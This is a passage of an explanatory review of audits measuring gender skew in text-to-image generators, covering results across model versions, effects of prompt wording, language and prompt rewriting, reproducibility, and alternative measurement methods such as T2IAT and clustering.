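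Balestri emphasises that the two generators respond differently to the same words, and that wording had a negligible effect on Gemini. But the four prompts rank in the same order for both generators, from most men to fewest. Some of the small differences for Gemini could be chance. Even so, "a human being" gave men 27 times as often as "someone" did. Plausibly, the words shift both generators in the same direction from very different starting points.

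He suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier excess of men in its images, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its training data. This is a guess, because the images don't show what either company did. DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion already had opposite gender defaults for the prompt "person" in 2023.

### Are newer generators less skewed?

Gupta and Brown designed their September 2026 audit around this question. Men appeared in 76.4 per cent of the 8,000 pictures from the four versions of Stable Diffusion they tested. They report a 95 per cent interval of 75.1 to 78.7 per cent, which is not centred on that figure. A simple binomial calculation gives about 75.5 to 77.3 per cent.

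Gupta and Brown conclude that newer versions are not reliably fairer. Average skew rose from the first version to the third, then fell almost to its original level. Their figures can also be used to separate the general tilt towards men from the contrast between jobs. In the table below, the shares for historically male jobs are derived from the other two columns of shares, and the shares for historically female jobs in the first two versions are derived from their average distance from the workforce.

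| Version | Men, all 20 jobs | Men, 10 historically male jobs | Men, 10 historically female jobs | Difference between the groups | Average skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | about 94% | about 60% | about 34 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | about 96% | about 59% | about 37 points | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 96.5% | 65.5% | 31 points | 32.5 points |
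| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 95.0% | 45.2% | 50 points | 29.1 points |

Whether the newest version is an improvement depends on the measure. Its tilt towards men is the smallest of the four, and its average skew is about the same as the oldest version's. The contrast between male and female jobs is the largest, because the newest version draws more women in the historically female jobs and hardly any more in the others. For pilots it went backwards, from 80 to 88 per cent men in the earlier versions to 98 per cent. Yet the contrast in the real workforce is about 61 points, so on that baseline the wider contrast is a move towards accuracy. Women's average shortfall against the workforce also shrank, from 31.2 points in Stable Diffusion XL to 20.4. (The summary's claim that women fall short "by 20–46pp on average" combines that 20.4 with the shortfall for historically female jobs alone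 in Stable Diffusion XL, 45.9.)

More seriously, other audits contradict Gupta and Brown's results for women's jobs. Gupta and Brown report that 35 to 42 per cent of the nurses were men. Naik and Nushi's crowd workers judged almost all the nurses from the first Stable Diffusion to be women, and Hammad and Sowah found no men among 50 nurses from Stable Diffusion XL, for which Gupta and Brown report 40 per cent. Girrbach and colleagues found an average of 96 per cent women in nursing jobs across models including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. For the average to be that high, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium must have drawn women at least 80 per cent of the time.

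The different prompts seem unlikely to explain gaps this large. Gupta and Brown also generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels and relied on DeepFace, which may have mistaken some women for men. Girrbach and colleagues used 1024 by 1024 for the Stable Diffusion models. Gupta and Brown's finding that men are a majority, 57.6 per cent, in historically female jobs is therefore much less secure than the surplus of men among programmers and engineers. The trend is also uncertain, because if faces became easier to classify in the newest version, part of the apparent increase in women would come from DeepFace making fewer mistakes.

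Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, found a similarly doubtful trend when they compared the attractiveness of generated faces with that of real photographs. The generated faces' advantage shrank by more than half from Midjourney 6 to Midjourney 8 according to automated measures, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale according to human raters. Automated measures built on photographs of real people may work differently on newer generated images.

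Other comparisons between versions show little change. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) reports bias scores of 0.752 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 across 100 prompts. Prompts about professions produced the most skewed results in both models. In Girrbach and colleagues' data, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large exaggerated workforce imbalances somewhat more often than the older Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

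OpenAI's products have changed far more, though not in one direction. Naik and Nushi found almost no women among DALL-E 2's chief executives, while Hammad and Sowah found that 78 per cent of DALL-E 3's were women. In Contreras's audit, the later GPT Image 1 drew men in 96 per cent of male-typed jobs and 88 per cent of jobs without a strong stereotype. These audits used different prompts, but wording alone probably doesn't explain differences this large.

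Gupta and Brown also tested GPT Image 1, with 20 pictures for each of five occupations. Men made up 70 per cent of the people according to their table, or 68.5 per cent according to their text, compared with 84.5 per cent for the four open models. They describe the five as the occupations that the open models had stereotyped most, a choice that favours GPT Image 1 in the comparison. That description is also puzzling, because the five include nurses, who were relatively balanced in the open models.

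### Which findings recur

The audits used different prompts, labels and lists of jobs, so their percentages are not a league table.

| Audit | Generators | Prompts | Pictures | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and Nushi, 2023 | DALL-E 2, first Stable Diffusion | "Person", occupations, traits | 50 per prompt | Three crowd workers | "Person": 70% men in DALL-E 2, 66% women in Stable Diffusion |
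| Girrbach and colleagues, 2025 | Five open models | 3,217, in five wordings | 3,217,000 (2,293,295 usable) | Vision-language model | Nursing 96% women, construction 1% |
| Contreras, September 2025 | 13 commercial models | 75 | 965 | Aymara's software | 93.0% men in male-typed jobs, 22.5% in female-typed |
| Balestri, February 2026 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, GPT Image 1.5 | 4 | 3,200 | DeepFace | 93.7% women in Gemini, 70.6% men in GPT |
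| Klassert and colleagues, June 2026 | Five, including DALL-E 3 | 1,057, in English and German | 21,140 | FairFace | Three lean to men, one about even, one leans to women |
| Gupta and Brown, September 2026 | Four Stable Diffusion versions | 100 | 8,000 | DeepFace | 76.4% men; 57.6% in historically female jobs |
| *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, October 2026 | Midjourney | 134 | 134 | — | 73.9% men |

The most dependable finding is that the gender shown in the images varies with the kind of work. Audits have found this in open and commercial models, with human and automated labels, and with lists of 20 to 575 occupations. Nova Canvas and DALL-E 3 are the main exceptions.

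A general tilt towards men is common but varies by generator. It is strong in most versions of Stable Diffusion and in Recraft V3, and weak or absent in Imagen 4 and Gen-4. DALL-E 3 leaned towards women in one audit, as did Gemini Flash 2.5 Image for prompts that didn't mention a job. Results for FLUX vary. Klassert and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev leaned towards women, while Girrbach and colleagues found more men in FLUX's pictures and Contreras found 69 per cent men in the later FLUX 1.1.

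Most audits that compare generated images with the American workforce find that generators overrepresent men in male-dominated jobs. In Contreras's audit, the men's share was on average about 12 percentage points higher than in the workforce. Results for female-dominated jobs are less consistent. Contreras found a difference too small to distinguish from chance, Girrbach and colleagues found that the difference varied by model, and Gupta and Brown found a large overrepresentation of men that the other audits do not support.

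### How old the evidence is

Gupta and Brown published in 2026, but the newest of their four main models, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, dates from 2024. They left out Stable Diffusion 3.5 because their graphics card could not run it. Klassert and colleagues published a study of Midjourney 6.1 in June 2026, and by October Alvero and colleagues were reporting on Midjourney 8.

Audits of commercial services can be published faster. Contreras published within six weeks of his last test, and Balestri tested the latest versions available on 28 January 2026 and published in February. But the services change quickly. Alvero and colleagues' audit already includes OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, so the opposite defaults Balestri found may no longer match what users of either company's products get.

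Old results are still useful because people keep using old models. Gupta and Brown use the term "deployment gap" for cases where a widely used version is more skewed than both its predecessor and its successor, as with Stable Diffusion XL. They don't report how many people use each version, so readers can't judge from their work how much the gap matters.

There is little evidence on gender for the current systems. Dai and colleagues tested Nano Banana 2, but with prompts they had selected because another generator produced stereotyped pictures from them. Alvero and colleagues cover 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including xAI's Grok Imagine and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 as well as those already named. Their main set of 30,240 pictures cannot reveal a default, because every prompt specifies "male" or "female", and their published analysis concerns attractiveness. They also made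 pictures from prompts that leave out the sex. By counting the men and women in those pictures, researchers could compare four years of generators on identical prompts, which they cannot do by combining the audits above.

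## Why do results change with wording, language and software?

Audits disagree partly because their prompts differ. In Balestri's audit, GPT Image 1.5 went from producing mostly men to mostly women when the prompt asked for "someone". *Beyond the Prompt*, the October 2025 study of hospital staff, ran a more controlled test. Every prompt began "high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR" and then asked for a portrait of a cardiologist, hospital director, nurse, paramedic or surgeon. The researchers described the portrait as "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral", or used no adjective. They ran six open-weight generators, whose files anyone can download, made 100 pictures for each combination and labelled them by hand.

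All 3,000 nurses were women. Men made up on average 92 to 100 per cent of surgeons in five of the generators, but 23 per cent in FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the average share of men across the four jobs other than nurse, calculated from the study's published counts.

| Generator | No adjective | "neutral" | "corporate" | "aesthetic" | "beautiful" | Widest range for one job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
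| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 33 points (paramedic) |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 87% | 92% | 26 points (cardiologist) |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 93% | 86% | 81% | 89% | 64% | 57 points (director) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 94% | 91% | 96% | 88% | 53% | 73 points (paramedic) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 91% | 86% | 84% | 91% | 66% | 62 points (paramedic) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 33% | 27% | 60% | 20% | 13% | 62 points (surgeon) |

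(For "corporate" paramedics, the counts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 list 94 men and 16 women in 100 pictures. If the correct number of men is 84, the widest range is 63 points.)

"Beautiful" lowered the share of men in every generator, as expected for a word that people apply more often to women. The study also concludes that "corporate" reinforces male depictions, but its counts support this mainly for FLUX.1-dev, where the share of male surgeons rose from 17 to 67 per cent. In HiDream-I1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, "corporate" portraits showed fewer men than portraits with no adjective. Even "neutral" cut the share of men among HiDream's hospital directors from 72 to 46 per cent. Prompt sensitivity (the standard deviation across wordings) is 25 points for FLUX.1-dev's surgeons, about twice the highest average Gupta and Brown found with plainer variations.

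### Why Qwen-Image barely moved

The study did not test why the generators differ, but part of the reason is probably that the same change in odds has little effect on a share that starts near 100 per cent. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 was asked for a "beautiful" paramedic, the share of men fell from 79 to 21 per cent, which divides the odds of a man by about 14. If an adjective had the same effect on a generator that draws 999 men in every 1,000 pictures, the share would fall only to 98.6 per cent, and there would be about a one in four chance that an audit of 100 pictures included no women. Qwen-Image may therefore respond to adjectives without a visible change in the counts. Its counts changed visibly only for paramedics, where the share of men fell from 100 to 67 per cent.

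The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image network, may also matter. Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1, whose results changed least, both use the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL for this step. FLUX.1-dev and the two versions of Stable Diffusion use older, simpler encoders. But HiDream combines both kinds, and its results changed about as much as those of Stable Diffusion XL. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just six generators and they also differ in their training data.

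Strong defaults also persist through larger changes to the prompt. *ContextBias* placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated scenes, using Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. In every generator, at least 98 per cent of the dancers were women and at least 94 per cent of the mechanics were men. Changing the scene moved these shares by no more than 8 percentage points. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate persistence. They also report that 92.1 per cent of their labels for people were stable under rewording, but the average label applied to only 1.8 per cent of the pictures. Statistical tests seldom detect changes in something so rare, so the 92.1 per cent figure is weak evidence about the stability of results for jobs with a more even gender split.

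Describing a job instead of naming it seems to have a more consistent effect. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, it changed the person pictured from a man to a woman for 13 of the 67 occupations and from a woman to a man for only two, an imbalance that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.007).

### When the language has no neutral word

German has no exact equivalent of the English "a doctor", which leaves gender open. "Doktor" is masculine, although by convention it also covers a doctor of unknown gender (the generic masculine). "Doktorin" can only mean a woman. Some writers combine the two with a "gender star", as in "Doktor*in". A prompt can also describe the work instead of naming the occupation, but "eine Person" (a person) is grammatically feminine. Anyone who translates an English audit into German has to choose among these forms.

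*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAGBIG, a set of prompts for comparing languages. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. Job nouns have a gender in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, only pronouns do in English and Japanese, and Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each of 3,630 prompts, the team made 100 pictures with a visible face in five multilingual generators and labelled the pictures with FairFace.

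Average skew was well above the level expected by chance in all nine languages. Describing the work instead of naming the job reduced skew on average but did not remove it, and the reduction varied by generator and language. In German, the gender star gave slightly lower skew than either the generic masculine or the description. The way software splits words may explain this. It splits "Jurist*in" (lawyer) into a masculine stem, a star and the feminine ending "in", which is almost the same input as the feminine "Juristin". In the team's examples, the star could change the person in the image from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse. It may therefore reduce skew for jobs that a generator draws as male and increase it for jobs it already draws as female.

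The descriptions also had drawbacks. MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts to produce 100 faces from descriptions, compared with 109 from job titles, while the newer CogView4 needed 106 instead of 100. Pictures made from descriptions also matched the job-title prompt less well, as measured by CLIP, partly because that prompt asked for a face and the descriptions often produced a person at work in a detailed setting.

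Low skew can also be a sign that the generator has not processed the prompt properly. In languages that a generator had not been trained on, skew fell close to chance because the pictures were almost random, and some prompts needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces. A multilingual audit therefore has to report both how well the pictures match the prompt and how evenly they are split by gender.

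Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link between a language's use of grammatical gender and its average skew. For example, MultiFusion was much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages distinguish male and female job titles in the same way (Rinner, 2025, in a statement for the Technical University of Munich). Masculine nouns may still have an effect, because average skew doesn't distinguish between a skew towards men and one towards women. If a masculine noun raised the share of men from 80 to 95 per cent among engineers and from 10 to 40 per cent among nurses, average skew would fall from 35 to 27.5 points, even though the noun added men in both jobs.

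Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, measured which way a noun's grammatical gender shifts the gender of the people pictured. They chose 200 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the feminine French "une sentinelle" (a guard) and the masculine German "der Wildfang" (a tomboy). They compared the pictures for these nouns with those for their English and Chinese equivalents, using the April 2025 versions of DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro. Masculine nouns produced 73 per cent men, compared with 22 per cent for their English equivalents. Imperfect translation may explain some of this difference, since a tomboy is a girl by definition but a "Wildfang" can be any wild child.

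Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect, producing 38 per cent women compared with about 35 per cent in English. The English figure is an average of the detailed results; the abstract gives 28 per cent. In DALL-E 3, the share of women was 28 percentage points lower for feminine German nouns than for their English equivalents.

The English-German comparison by Klassert and colleagues is harder to interpret. When German prompts named the job in the generic masculine, Playground 2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew men more than 80 per cent of the time. With English prompts, Playground drew men about 70 per cent of the time. Yet the combined results for all five generators seem to show less stereotyping in German. The share of men in construction and maintenance was 70 per cent in German and 86 per cent in English. In healthcare and social services, it was 41 per cent in German and 28 per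 cent in English.

The combined German results apparently include prompts with explicitly feminine job titles, which make up a quarter of the German prompts and have no English counterpart. These prompts could explain why there were fewer men in construction, but not why there were more in healthcare, which could be due to the generic masculine. Klassert and colleagues left the feminine prompts out when they calculated average skew, and found no significant difference between the languages. That is consistent with masculine nouns adding men in both kinds of job.

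DALL-E 3 was also an exception because its software rewrites German prompts in English before making the picture, so auditing it in German partly tests the translation.

### How a prompt can acquire a gender

Prompt rewriting inserts a language model between the user and the image generator. In its explicit form, it works like this:

1. The user types "a cab driver".
2. The software adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user normally does not see.
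3. Following that instruction, a language model writes a longer description.
4. A text encoder turns the description into numbers.
5. The image generator makes a picture from those numbers.

Gender can enter at the third step. When Park and colleagues used a language model to expand neutral job titles, the cab driver acquired "his weathered face" and a home health aide became "a professional woman in her late 40s". The image generator then only has to follow the text. The overall probability of a man is an average over the possible rewrites:

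P(man | prompt) = Σ P(rewrite | prompt) × P(man | rewrite).

Suppose the language model adds "his" to 60 per cent of requests, adds "her" to 10 per cent and leaves 30 per cent neutral. If the image generator always follows the pronoun and draws men for 80 per cent of neutral descriptions, the whole system draws men for 60 + 0 + 24 = 84 per cent of requests. If the generator instead drew men for half of the neutral descriptions, the total would fall only to 75 per cent.

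Gendered rewrites also occur outside Park and colleagues' benchmark. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that automatically revised prompts for people doing various activities often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age.

Rewriting can also reduce skew, and developers sometimes use it to add diversity. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* tested 14 job prompts with four pictures each. Twelve of the original prompts produced only men or only women. After language models rewrote the prompts to counter likely biases, the underrepresented gender was still missing for seven prompts with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude. The samples are small, but a perfectly even generator would miss that gender in about one of the 14 sets by chance, so the results for Mistral, ChatGPT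 and Claude are close to what an even generator would produce.

### What happened without the system prompt

In some generators, such as Qwen-Image, the language model processes the system prompt and the request together and passes its internal representation straight to the picture network, without writing out a new prompt. Qwen-Image's system prompt contains an instruction to give details such as colour, shape, size and texture, and does not mention gender.

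Park and colleagues isolated the effect of such instructions by removing them and keeping the user's prompt the same. The text representations became less strongly associated with either gender, and the language model used fewer gendered terms when the team had it put its representation into words. But the gender of the people in the pictures hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (a single category), the gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.917 for Qwen-Image and rose from 0.906 to 0.916 for SANA 1.5. Most of the gender skew in these two generators must therefore come from something other than the system prompt, such as the language model itself or the training pictures.

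Park and colleagues also report that the decoded text and the picture agreed on demographic attributes 64 per cent of the time, which they take as evidence that assumptions in the text carry over into the picture. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with chance, because two independent processes that each chose men 75 per cent of the time would agree on gender in 62.5 per cent of cases.

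Replacing the system prompt had a larger effect than removing it. In the team's method, FairPro, the generator's own language model first identifies which stereotypes the user's request might trigger. It then writes a new system prompt for that request, calling for variety only in attributes the user left open. The image generator needs no retraining. FairPro reduced the gender score to 0.816 for Qwen-Image and 0.771 for SANA 1.5. These are clear improvements, but if every prompt had the same split, a score of 0.816 would still mean that roughly nine in ten pictures for each prompt showed the same gender.

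Simpler changes worked less well than FairPro. For neutral job prompts, a fixed fairness instruction made the combined score for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance slightly worse in both generators. For Qwen-Image, it raised the score from 0.859 to 0.880, where higher is worse, while FairPro lowered it to 0.804. Rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the original system prompt made little difference. FairPro increased total generation time by about 5 per cent for Qwen-Image and 23 per cent for SANA 1.5. It also made SANA 1.5's pictures match these prompts slightly less well.

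### Testing a model or testing a product

A company may offer an image model as downloadable weights, through a programming interface and in a consumer app. Audits of the three can test different systems even if the model's name is the same.

| What the auditor tests | What the auditor can control | What can change without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Files, settings, seeds and any rewriting | Nothing, if the auditor keeps the files and software |
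| Programming interface | Prompt and the settings on offer | The model behind a name, the system prompt, the rewriting |
| Consumer app | Mainly the prompt | All of these, plus any use of account settings or earlier conversations |

*Beyond the Prompt* used only open-weight generators because closed products hide their prompt rewriting and settings, which may change without users knowing.

Even one company's programming interfaces can differ. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes a dedicated image interface and another in which a general language model calls an image tool. OpenAI states that this language model "will automatically revise your prompt". The software returns the revised text with the picture, so an auditor can count the gendered words to see whether the language model supplied the gender. By default, the model also determines whether the tool makes a new picture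 or edits one already in the conversation. An auditor who requests 20 pictures of engineers in one conversation could therefore get several versions of the same engineer instead of independent draws.

Software updates can change results for individual descriptions without changing the average much. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on prompts about human traits and found average gender skews of 0.391, 0.357 and 0.411, but the gender or race favoured for a given description could change between versions. Researchers can rerun old versions of Stable Diffusion if they have the files, but a commercial service may withdraw the version that an audit tested. OpenAI's guide already lists two GPT Image 2.5 models, which succeed the GPT Image 1.5 model that Balestri tested.

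For others to be able to repeat an audit, it has to record at least the following:

- every prompt in its original language, including phrases about picture quality and the grammatical form of each job title;
- the exact version of the generator, the interface or app, and the date of each request;
- for downloaded weights, the model files, text encoders, random seeds, picture size and generation settings;
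- for a service, the type of account, its location and personalisation settings, and whether each request began a new conversation;
- the system prompt if it is available, and every revised prompt;
- all refusals and discarded pictures, along with the pictures that the audit counted and their labels.

Studies need to identify the exact model files they used because developers often distribute compressed versions. *Beyond the Prompt* used 8-bit versions of four of its six generators, and lists these along with settings such as guidance strength, which controls how closely a picture follows the text. Guidance strength was 1.0 for FLUX.1-dev and 8.0 for Stable Diffusion XL.

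Even with a complete record, auditors cannot rerun prompts on the earlier version of a service that has changed. But they can check for changes during the audit by running the same prompt at the beginning and the end, in a new conversation each time.

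## What can be measured beyond the share of men and women?

A headcount reduces each picture to one label, "man" or "woman". Some researchers avoid the label by comparing pictures with one another. Others record gender along with what the people in the pictures are doing, holding and wearing.

### Comparing pictures instead of labelling people

The Text-to-Image Association Test (T2IAT) is named after a psychological test that infers people's associations, such as women with family and men with careers, from how quickly they sort words. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed T2IAT to work even on pictures that show nobody clearly or show several people, which headcounts tend to exclude.

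The test needs three sets of pictures for each subject. For librarians, one set comes from a neutral prompt ("a photo of a librarian"), one from masculine versions of the prompt and one from feminine versions. An image encoder, in this case CLIP, turns every picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The association of a neutral picture x is

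association(x) = average of cos(x, a) − average of cos(x, b),

where a runs over the masculine pictures of the same subject and b over the feminine ones. A positive value means that x looks more like the masculine pictures. To compare two subjects X and Y, the test takes the difference between their average associations:

S = average association of X − average association of Y.

The effect size, d, is S divided by the pooled standard deviation of the associations. An invented example with two neutral pictures of each subject shows the arithmetic.

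| Neutral picture | Similarity to masculine pictures | Similarity to feminine pictures | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Programmer 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Librarian 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Librarian 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.01 |

The averages are 0.04 for programmers and −0.02 for librarians, so S, the difference between them, is 0.06. Dividing S by the pooled standard deviation of about 0.022 gives a d of about 2.7. A general tilt towards men would raise both averages by a similar amount and mostly cancel out of S. S is therefore better suited to measuring stereotyping than the association of a single subject, which also reflects the tilt.

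To check whether chance could explain S, the test shuffles the neutral prompts between the two subjects 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled difference is larger than the observed one. Each prompt moves with all its pictures, so the test accounts for the grouping of pictures by prompt, which many headcounts leave out.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten pictures per prompt. Pictures of people focusing on a career were closer to the masculine versions than pictures of people focusing on family were (S = 0.026, d = 0.64, p < 0.001). For science and the arts, S was not much smaller (0.019), but the associations varied more from picture to picture, so d was only 0.19 and p was 0.20. They concluded that the generator lacks the familiar bias about science and the arts.

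Their own small check with human viewers suggests that the generator does not treat science and the arts alike. Three students looked at 20 neutral pictures for each subject and chose the gender each picture seemed closer to. They associated 75 per cent of the science pictures and 30 per cent of the arts pictures with men, a wider gap than the one between career (75 per cent) and family (40 per cent). Either the test missed a difference that people could see, or it had too few prompts to detect it.

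In the occupation results, programmers and pharmacists were closer to the masculine pictures, and librarians and primary school teachers to the feminine ones, as the stereotypes would predict. Surprisingly, chemists were also closer to the feminine pictures, although Gupta and Brown found few women among the scientists that the same version drew. The two results could both be right, because chemists are only one kind of scientist. Or the association score may have reflected something other than the person's gender.

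### Clusters instead of genders

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, also began with pictures whose prompts name an identity. They wrote 68 prompts of the form "photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", combining a range of ethnic terms with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person". Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 made 2,040 pictures from these prompts. Software then sorted the pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity, without using the prompts.

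The team interprets each cluster afterwards by looking at which prompts are most common in it. One cluster, for example, consists mainly of pictures generated from prompts for white men and for white people of unstated gender. The team then generated 210 portraits per generator for each of 146 occupations and assigned every portrait to its nearest cluster. The example cluster received 40.1 per cent of the portraits, while the four clusters in which prompts for women were most common received 25.5 per cent in total.

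To compare generators, the team ranked the occupations by the percentage of American workers in each who are women, then divided them into fifths. The table shows the percentage of portraits that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

| Occupations, by women's share of workers | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
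| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

In all three generators, the share of women in the images rises with their share of the real jobs. It is lower than their real share across almost the whole range of jobs, and DALL·E 2 has the largest shortfall. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes close to the real share in the jobs with the fewest and the most women, but not in jobs that are more evenly split. Contreras later found the same weakness in commercial generators.

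The comparison with the workforce is less exact than it looks in the table. A cluster associated with "woman" also contains pictures generated from prompts for non-binary people, and some pictures of women fall into other clusters. So the 32.2 per cent of portraits in these clusters is not the exact share that show women. Comparisons between the three generators are more reliable, because the same clusters are used for all of them.

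Luccioni and colleagues chose clusters because they did not want to assign a gender or ethnicity to anyone. The method avoids labelling each portrait directly, but once a cluster counts as a "woman" cluster, every portrait in it counts towards women, so the method still labels portraits by gender indirectly. Dong and Wang doubt that any method can completely avoid predicting gender, and their doubt applies here. Clusters have an advantage over two labels because they preserve differences within a gender, such as the several distinct looks that the generators gave to women.

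### What does the encoder add?

Both methods depend on an encoder that learned from captioned pictures, much like the generator under test. If the encoder has learned to associate computers with men, it might treat a picture of an empty office as masculine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether CLIP adds bias of its own.

The design of T2IAT removes part of this problem. The masculine and feminine comparison pictures both show programmers, so a computer in the neutral picture should make it more similar to both sets. Details that differ between the two sets still have an effect. If the generator puts its male programmers in dark rooms and its female programmers in bright ones, a dark room will make a neutral picture of a woman more similar to the male set. How much the lighting counts compared with the face depends on the encoder.

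Whether such details are noise depends on what the researcher wants to know. *GLEaN* (2026), which presents a method for making generators' biases visible to the public, reports that bias extends to appearance, setting, social identity and emotional tone. Some of the captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion associate nurses with dolls and sexualised costumes. A score that responds to the costume captures part of the stereotype, but it no longer measures how often nurses are shown as women.

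Changing the encoder directly tests its influence. Luccioni and colleagues preferred the embeddings of BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, because they could direct it to the person by asking about appearance. They used entropy to measure how widely each generator's occupation portraits spread across 48 clusters (the maximum is about 5.6). BLIP's embeddings gave 3.64 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.07 for DALL·E 2, while CLIP's gave 3.59 and 3.46. Switching from BLIP to CLIP kept the generators in the same order but reduced the gap between these two by more than three quarters.

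Software that turns pictures into words instead of numbers is not neutral either. The same team had one program write a caption for each portrait and another answer the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Nearly 98 per cent of the captions contained a gendered word, although nobody had asked about gender, and none described anyone as non-binary. Only about 46 per cent of the one-word answers were gendered. Both programs processed the same pictures, so the difference comes from the programs and the form of their answers.

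*SCALEX* (2025) uses the generator's own internal representations instead of an outside encoder. It checks whether the representation of "a doctor" is closer to that of the "male" or the "female" version. This shows what the generator associates with the word, though viewers see only the finished picture.

### Letting a language model choose what to test

In all of these tests, a researcher decides in advance to look at gender. Open-ended methods instead use a language model to choose which attributes to examine. In OpenBias, which Moreno D'Incà and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model reads captions and proposes attributes that might be biased. For a caption about someone cooking, these might include the cook's gender, the cook's age and the kind of kitchen. A program that answers questions about pictures then checks each attribute in the generated images.

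TIBET, which Aditya Chinchure and colleagues presented in the same year, tests each prompt separately. A language model lists the ways in which pictures for that prompt might be biased and writes counterfactual prompts that change the attribute in question. If pictures for "a doctor" resemble those for "a male doctor" more than those for "a female doctor", the prompt has a masculine default. The method is close to T2IAT, except that a language model generates the comparisons.

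These methods can find a pattern that the researchers had not thought of, but only if it appears in the language model's output, which is most likely for stereotypes that people have already written about. They also test many attributes at once, so they need a correction for multiple testing. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also object in *Strike a POSE* that both methods look for attributes that vary among the people a prompt produces, and so do not measure how a person of a given gender is shown.

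### Grading how stereotyped a picture is

IMPLICIT-Bench, by Dai and colleagues, uses recorded stereotypes rather than ones proposed by a model. Each entry names a subject, a stereotypical attribute and its opposite, such as a mover, a man and a woman. The benchmark turns each entry into three prompts for the same scene. In this example, one prompt is "a mover helping with relocation", which doesn't mention gender, and the other two specify a man or a woman.

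A vision-language model sees the entry and one picture, and grades from 0 to 5 how strongly the picture reflects the stereotype. A grade of 0 means that the picture is neutral or contradicts the stereotype, 3 that the stereotype is clearly visible but not exaggerated, and 5 that the depiction is blatant. If n, s and a are the grades of the neutral, stereotypical and opposite pictures, the lean of the neutral picture is

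lean = |n − a| − |n − s|.

Suppose the neutral picture is graded 4, the stereotypical one 5 and the counter-stereotypical one 1. The neutral picture is 3 points from the counter-stereotypical one and 1 point from the stereotypical one, so the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, toward the stereotype. A man carrying boxes and a muscle-bound man carrying a piano would be the same result in a count of men and women, but their grades can differ.

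For the main results, Dai and colleagues used a simpler question, where the judge chooses between the two attributes or says the picture shows neither. Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52.5 per cent of its neutral pictures and the opposite in 5.4 per cent. Those figures apply only to prompts that the team had selected because they brought out stereotypes in this generator.

When all three pictures from a neutral prompt had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97.3 per cent of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 53.5 per cent of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31.0 per cent of the pictures that were supposed to show the opposite. Every sampled picture showed a man when the prompt asked for a woman mover. When none of the pictures from a neutral prompt had shown the stereotype, it followed the two kinds of request about equally often, at 37.7 and 38.9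 per cent.

Selection does not explain this gap. For entries with the strongest defaults, the gap was 45.7 percentage points on new random seeds and 58.6 points in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used in the selection. Counting the men and women in images from gender-neutral prompts can reveal the default, but it does not show whether users can override it by asking.

These results cover eleven kinds of stereotype together, and only 370 of the 1,831 entries are filed under gender. Some of those do not contrast men with women, such as one that compares wealthy gentlemen with homeless ones. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about stereotypes in general than about the gender of people in pictures.

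### Do the grades match people's judgement?

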